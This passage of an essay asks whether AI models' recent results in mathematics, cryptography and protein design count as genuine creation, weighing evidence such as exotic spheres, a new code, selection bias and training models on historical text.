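Two spaces are topologically the same if we can match their points continuously in both directions, and smoothly the same if we can do so without creating corners or creases. An exotic sphere is a smooth space that is topologically the same as an ordinary sphere but not smoothly the same. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that none exist in four dimensions.

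In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI published disproofs found by an internal model. The Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026), which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many such spheres.

To prove that two spaces differ, mathematicians look for an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match. The number of holes, for example, distinguishes a doughnut from a ball. It can't distinguish an exotic sphere from an ordinary one, because both have the same holes. To prove that a sphere is exotic, mathematicians need an invariant that depends on smoothness and has a different value for that sphere than for an ordinary one.

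The model's two proofs use different kinds of invariant, and people had already worked on both. One proof follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop and describes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined a few years earlier. The other proof uses equations for monopoles and is the only one that has been formalised in Lean. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that OpenAI presented the material as raw research output.

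So people supplied the question and many of the methods, but they had had those methods for some time without finding an exotic sphere. In Boden's terms this looks more like exploration than a change of rules, but the model still found something that many topologists had looked for.

### A new code and an old trick

The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 include better evidence of a new concept. One result is a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles where each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it can be extremely hard to tell whether a puzzle has a solution that obeys nearly all the rules or only solutions that break nearly all of them.

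Proofs in this area often rely on codes. A code turns a short message into a longer string with enough redundancy that reading a few symbols can test whether the string is likely to be valid. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written, but thought it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither of the standard ones that researchers had tried, and Moshkovitz still suspects there is a more natural proof.

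This bears on Herbelot's argument that a network with fixed weights can only explore a box it already has. The model defined the code while making its argument, then proved things about it. We have only one expert's first impression, from the night the paper appeared. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so the code works even if that impression is wrong.

Other results in the same release reused human ideas in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative, and repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Much of human mathematics also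 applies known tricks to new problems, so a definition of creation that excludes such work by AI would exclude it too.

### A broken signature scheme and new proteins

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents and a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a key strength of 128 bits reduces the number of steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ (roughly 3 × 10³⁸) to about 2⁶⁴ (roughly 2 × 10¹⁹).

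Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding this attack. The model found it in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the work. This is convincing evidence that the attack is correct, because they had as much reason as anyone to look for a mistake in it.

Willison (2026) quotes one of the human prompts from Anthropic's cryptography work in a blog post. In it, the researcher told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for proper research. The word "again" at the start suggests that the researcher had to insist. But the prompt contains no cryptography. The researcher set a standard for the result and told the model to keep going, as a supervisor might.

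Researchers test protein designs in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so about 10¹³⁰ different chains of 100 amino acids are possible. Biologists call a designed protein "de novo" if its designer didn't start from a natural one. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins to bind to chosen targets, with help from specialised models. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests.

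A chain picked at random would almost never do that, so the models must have used a lot of what people had learned about proteins. But roughly nine in ten designs failed, and the models could not tell in advance exactly which ones would. The data processing inequality sets this limit. The designs were new before anyone tested them, but researchers had to test them in the laboratory to learn which ones worked.

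### How many problems, and which ones?

A company can choose which results to publish, so striking examples may mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, each found for less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, in its October release, published results on 372 of them, roughly 9%. OpenAI described 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

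Lists of open problems made before the results came out are harder to bias. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to problems on lists such as Hilbert's or Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls this a crude measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

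djbinder also looked at how many of the results were counterexamples. This matters because a computer can sometimes find one without any new idea. Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer try out numbers until it found that

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

AI results would be weak evidence of creation if most were of this kind, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Not every counterexample comes from trying one number after another, as the exotic sphere shows.

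### Who asked the question?

Sceptics can correctly object that people chose all these problems, and that choice has value. Tao (2026) observes that anybody can produce open problems at will, for example by asking for a digit of pi extremely far along. Hardly any such problem is worth solving. Good problems are scarce, and Tao worries that mathematicians are running out of them.

But we don't usually credit an answer to the person who asked the question. Andrew Wiles gets the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although Fermat wrote it down more than 350 years earlier. Models can also choose their own problems, as the agent that studied ant colonies did, but nobody has shown that they can regularly find ones that mathematicians will care about.

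The more serious version of this reply is that people supplied part of the answer. Marcus makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis, where an exceptionally talented mathematician steered the work, and he is right that Alpöge did more than type in one request and wait. The point applies less well to the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a report by Konstantin Kakaes in *Quanta Magazine* that Torres cites. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the method as a link to the problem, perhaps some encouragement such as "you got this!", and an hour or two of waiting. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so we have to rely on its account of the rest.

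One group of mathematicians complained that they "did not ask for this work to be done", and Aaronson replied that nobody had asked Ramanujan either. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with the view that the results are uncreative because people asked for them.

People may also still be better at finding concepts that make a whole subject easier for others. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that the value of mathematics lies more in concepts and understanding than in theorems. Bessis's own second-best theorem is very easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, so the creative work must have gone into the preliminaries. A model given a finished statement doesn't have to do that work. The new code in the Unique Games proof suggests that models can devise concepts for their own use, but finding one that makes a whole subject easier for other people is a much larger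 achievement, and none of these results has yet been shown to contain such a concept.

### Is it just search with a checker?

Another reply is that a machine that tries things until a checker accepts one isn't creating anything. A program could, in principle, test every possible string of symbols in Lean. It would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, but we would not call the program creative.

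But it would never finish. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. A computer that had tested a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. Checking is useful only if something proposes candidates that have a reasonable chance of being right, and proposing them is the interesting part of the work. Human mathematicians also try one approach after another and discard most of them.

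The checker also doesn't always take part in the search. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, for the ten August results, the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and only then was it used to translate the arguments into Lean, which confirmed them.

The only part of the objection that remains is Sutton's point that a generator alone can't sort its good ideas from its bad ones. The October model failed on about nine problems in ten, and some of its published proofs turned out to be wrong. If we credit anything with these discoveries, we should often credit the model together with whatever checked its work, whether Lean, a laboratory or a reader.

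De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that passing the checker isn't enough, even in mathematics. They hold that people must also be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By this standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody can follow are not yet a proof. That may be the right way to use the word, and it explains why many mathematicians are unhappy. But the standard concerns what the result is worth to us. An argument can be new even if nobody understands it, and this one also established something that nobody knew.

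### Work without a checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which leaves out most of what people value in art. A developer can use a proof checker such as Lean to reward a model automatically for a correct proof, but no equivalent exists for checking whether a sentence in a novel reveals something about a marriage.

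Art has no checker like those in mathematics, so models' mathematical discoveries are not a good basis for inferring that they can write great fiction. The comparisons with professional writers suggest that older models, at least, could not. But the lack of a checker doesn't mean that a model's art can't be new. It makes originality harder to establish in any art, including human poems, which we judge by reading them, arguing about them and seeing which ones last.

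### Training a model on the past

The training data for all these models included nearly everything published on the problems they solved. To test how far a model can go beyond its training data, we could train one only on text up to some past date and see whether it reaches later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a 1911 cutoff to test whether the model can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Since we know the answer and how people reached it, we could also recognise partial success.

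Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it the results of experiments that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla thought it was too small to reason properly, but its output sometimes included the idea that light consists of definite quantities of energy, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, called talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Given example programs in Python, a language from 1991, it could write a few very simple new ones. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

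These achievements are modest, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Talkie was trained on less than 2% as much text as Llama 3.1, and a model that can't reason well about anything won't discover relativity, regardless of when its training text ends.

A success could be misleading too, because later text easily gets into the training data. A scan of an 1890 book may include a modern introduction, and a library catalogue may give a reprint the date of the original. Talkie's developers tried to filter out such material, but an earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the final one still contained some details of the Second World War. One modern page about curved space could spoil a test of whether a model can arrive at general relativity on its own. Developers also tend to use a present-day model to grade the historical model's answers during later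 training, which can pass on modern habits. The earlier version of talkie began producing listicles after this kind of training.

Even with perfectly clean text, whoever writes the question knows the answer. In 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and some had tried to explain this with an undiscovered planet. A tester who asks the model about Mercury, and then about what a person would feel in a falling lift, has picked out two of the clues that turned out to matter from among hundreds that didn't, which Einstein had to do without help.
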